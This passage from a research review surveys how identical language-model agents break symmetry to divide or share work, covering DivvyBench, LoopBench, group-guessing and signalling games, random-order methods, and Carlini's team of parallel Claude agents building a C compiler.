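With the plain prompt, each agent tended to pick the target that stood out in its own list, so reversing one list divided the work almost as well as fair random choices would have, without changing the model or its sampling. The reversal also made it almost impossible for the agents to meet at one target. An operator who shuffles task lists to prevent collisions could therefore cause failures wherever two agents have to work on the same thing.

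Agents given the Theory of Scene prompt coped better because they could rebuild a common order. They followed the displayed order in 93.8% of their decisions when the lists matched, and sorted the targets by name in 61.7% of their decisions when one list was reversed.

Different instructions can also make two copies of a model act differently. When the first agent used the plain prompt and the second used a prompt to predict its partner, they finished 97.3% of Competitive episodes, more than when both agents used either prompt. When the prompts were swapped, they finished only 74.0%. The agents also had different labels, so the result depended on which agent got which prompt as well as on the prompts being different.

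### Getting out of a loop

In DivvyBench, agents that make the same mistake can review it and try something else. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is enough. Each agent is a node in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 and chooses one of two colours, trying not to match its neighbours. An odd ring always has at least one matching pair, so the best result is a single conflict. All the agents choose at the same time, so if all the agents in a ring of 3 are red and each switches to avoid its neighbours, all three become blue, then red again.

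The researchers ran each model five times for 15 steps at temperature 1.0. Agents saw their own and their neighbours' past colours and could keep private notes. The main score, proximity, is 100% if the ring always has the fewest possible conflicts and 0% if it never improves on its starting state.

| Method | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
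| Random colours | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Soft Colorer (reconsiders with probability 0.3) | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better than the small GPT-4.1 Nano, but on the two smaller rings it barely beat random colours. A ring of three has three conflicts when all the nodes match and one otherwise, so the score is the share of steps in which the nodes did not all match. Fair coin flips would average 75%. o3's advantage was that it stopped when it reached a good state. On the ring of 11, its moves increased the number of conflicts in only 1% of steps, compared with 33% for random colours.

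The agents' notes show how they resolved their colour conflicts. At first they only avoided their neighbours' colours. After a few failures, some wrote that an agent in conflict should wait a turn before switching. If every agent adopted that rule at once, all would wait and then all would switch. In one ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and the ring was down to one conflict at the next step. It therefore mattered that the agents did not all change strategy together, and sampling at temperature 1.0 could have caused them to diverge.

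But the agents were not anonymous, because each prompt gave the agent's own node number and those of its neighbours. In a smaller trial, GPT-5.1 used the numbers directly and wrote that the agent with the smallest one should switch while the others stay. Parsaee and colleagues did not test the agents without the numbers, so it is unclear from their results how much o3 depended on them.

GPT-4.1 Nano had the same numbers and temperature but almost always stayed in the loop, so agents can have the means to behave differently and not use them. However, one model can pass a good strategy to another. A smaller model, o3-mini, had never escaped a ring of three on its own, but did so in two of three trials when the researchers put o3's notes in its prompt.

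### Guessing a total together

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a group game that requires a looser division of work. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten agents whose guesses are always identical can't reach a target of 203, because their total is a multiple of ten.

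Riedl ran 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, using groups of 3 to 15 agents and temperatures from 0 to 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, which would turn a 50% chance into 60%. Each extra agent reduced the odds by about 8%. The temperature effect is an average over the whole range, so success could drop more sharply near 0, where accidental differences would matter most.

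In a second set of games, groups of ten agents played at temperature 1 under three conditions. With plain instructions, the agents' guesses were related over time but showed little sign of complementing one another. Giving each agent a persona, with a name, occupation and personality, made them differ in stable ways. Only groups that had both personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do also adjusted to one another in ways that served the goal. This resembles the DivvyBench result with labels, because a persona makes an agent different, but the agent still needs a reason to use that difference for the task.

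### Copies that know about their partner

Telling an agent that its partner is an identical copy can make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this with a signalling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light for its partner, who must guess the animal. The players have not agreed on what the light means. The first player can also pay to show the animal directly, which is the safe choice. GPT-5.2 paid about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was the same model, it paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. It apparently acted as though a copy would find the same signal natural, even though it had no consistent convention for using the light.

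Two other games require the agents to take different roles. In Narrow Tunnel, the agents start at opposite ends and have to swap places, but the middle tile holds only one agent. The researchers modelled it on two Waymo cars that each tried to let the other through. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast solved it in all 50 trials, and two copies of GPT-5.2 failed once. In Brittle Bridge, both agents must cross a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for more than one turn in a row. The Grok pair failed in 14% of trials and the GPT-5.2 pair in 10%.

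Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction to reject arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. This helped in the signalling game, where both models always chose the safe option. But on the bridge, Grok's failures rose from 14% to 30%. The bridge no longer collapsed, because each agent waited for the other to go first. One agent has to cross first, but any rule for choosing between two similar agents could just as well be reversed. Making agents cautious about such rules can therefore stop identical copies from dividing work.

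Newer models coordinate much better, at least when they can prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 30, 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave coding agents up to two hours to write and improve a program that plays a cooperative game, then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen layout from the game Overcooked V2, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 on average when paired with themselves and 137 with programs from other runs. For neural networks that had trained only with copies of themselves, the score fell from 154 to −55. Some of the agents' programs adopted complementary roles.

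These results show that language models can coordinate with unfamiliar partners, but the experiments didn't test identical copies that receive identical inputs. Each run began with a differently worded prompt, and in Overcooked V2 the agents wrote separate instructions for each player's position. Chirra and colleagues varied the prompts so that programs couldn't do well by relying on conventions that arise only from identical wording.

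### Turning random numbers into an order

Copies can use randomness much more effectively if they can send even one message. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) study small neural networks, not language models, in a game equivalent to the two-task example. Two players with the same network choose between two actions and score only if their choices differ.

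In this method, each player draws its own random number and announces it. Each player then processes information only about teammates with higher numbers, so the player with the highest number acts almost alone. Because the players process different information, training can teach them to choose different actions.

Players with this method succeeded every time. Those using standard methods with a shared network succeeded half the time when they sampled their actions and never when they took the highest-scoring one. With three players and three actions, sampling succeeded 22% of the time, as expected from fair random choices (3!/3³ ≈ 0.22), while this method again succeeded every time.

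The announcement lets the players exceed the 50% limit for two tasks because they now need to draw different numbers rather than different tasks, and the numbers can come from a much larger range. The birthday formula then applies with 2ᵏ possible numbers in place of the number of tasks, where k is the number of random bits each player draws. Two players with 10 bits each have a 99.9% chance of drawing different numbers. For sixteen players with 32 bits each, the chance of any match is about 3 in 100 million. Once the players have compared numbers, each can use its place in the order as a label.

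Patil and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, as a source of unstructured noise. It did no better than the standard methods. In a battle game based on StarCraft, they trained teams on one scenario and tested them on a larger one. Teams with the random order won 49.7% of the larger battles, and teams with dropout or no added randomness won none. In the original scenario, however, teams with the random order won only 83% of battles, while the others won all of them.

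The researchers conclude that the structure of the randomness matters, not just its presence. The dropout test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because dropout is normally switched off after training, so the noise may have been absent when the teams played. Still, like dropout, rounding noise in a language model may change what a copy writes but doesn't give the copies numbers they can compare.

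In a food-gathering game, the random order made little difference. Food kept reappearing in new places, so each player already saw a different situation. Agents working on real projects often see different situations too.

### Locks and roles in a software project

The Claude agents that collided over the Linux kernel were part of a larger experiment in 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in about two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. No central agent handed out work. Each agent had its own copy of the code, chose what to do next and sent its changes to a shared repository.

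Carlini reports that Claude usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. If all the agents find the same problem obvious, they all pick it, so Carlini gave them a simple lock. Before starting a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that managed the shared code, accepted one claim and forced the other agent to pick something else.

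A lock like this works even if the copies behave identically. Two agents could send the same claim at the same moment, and the shared store would still accept one first. The losing agent then receives different information than the winner does, so even a deterministic model can choose differently.

Identical agents might still waste some time claiming tasks. If 16 of them always tried to claim the same next task, one would get the first task, the other 15 would try for the second, and so on. They would need up to 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 attempts before every agent had a task, compared with 16 if each agent already had a number and a rule for matching numbers to tasks. But a failed claim wastes much less time than a duplicated bug fix.

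Locks work only if there are separate tasks to claim. The agents had such tasks when they were fixing failing tests, and later when each worked on getting a different open-source program to compile. They had none during the kernel build.

Carlini solved this by changing what each agent saw. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the agent could hand more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let the agents find different bugs in different files. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

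This randomness came from outside the model and was private to each agent. It came with a rule that each agent fix whatever failed in its share of the files. Like the reversed lists in DivvyBench, the randomness changed which task was the obvious choice for each agent.

Carlini also gave some agents fixed roles. One made the compiler faster, another sped up the programs the compiler produced, and others reviewed the design and wrote documentation. Another removed duplicated code, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed. A lock on a task's name can't prevent this duplication, since two agents with different tasks may need the same helper function. Conflicts between the agents' changes were also frequent, though Claude could usually resolve them.

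### Tool results, timing or rounding?

Agents on a real project can diverge for many reasons at once. They start at different times, read different versions of the code and get different test results. Their samplers may draw different random numbers, and their requests may run in different batches. We can't tell from Carlini's account which of these differences came first, because nobody held the others fixed.

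Rounding is the smallest of these influences, but it can act before an agent has used any tool. In the batching tests by Chu and colleagues, it changed around one token in a hundred or fewer, whereas a tool result can add hundreds of new tokens to an agent's input. If one agent's test fails on the parser and another's fails on the code generator, the two have good reasons to do different things. A token changed by rounding usually affects only an agent's wording, but it can also change which command the agent runs.

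Timing can separate agents even when the model is deterministic, because identical replies can take different amounts of time to arrive. If one agent's request waits longer in a queue, the other agent reaches the lock first. Two agents that would write the same plan can then divide the work, as long as the second can see the first one's claim before it begins.

DivvyBench removes these other influences. Its agents act at the same moment and use no tools, so at temperature 0 with identical prompts, little except numerical noise could make them behave differently. They finished one episode in 150. In the kernel build, by contrast, the agents had separate machines, their own histories and plenty of time to diverge, but they all worked on the same bug until Carlini gave them different files to test.

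An experiment could separate the causes of different task choices by giving pairs of identical agents recorded tool results and a fixed schedule, then switching batch-invariant kernels on and off. If the pairs chose different tasks only with the kernels off, rounding differences would be the cause. A second set of pairs could receive live tool results with the kernels on. In both cases, the researchers would need to count differences in the tasks chosen and ignore differences in wording.
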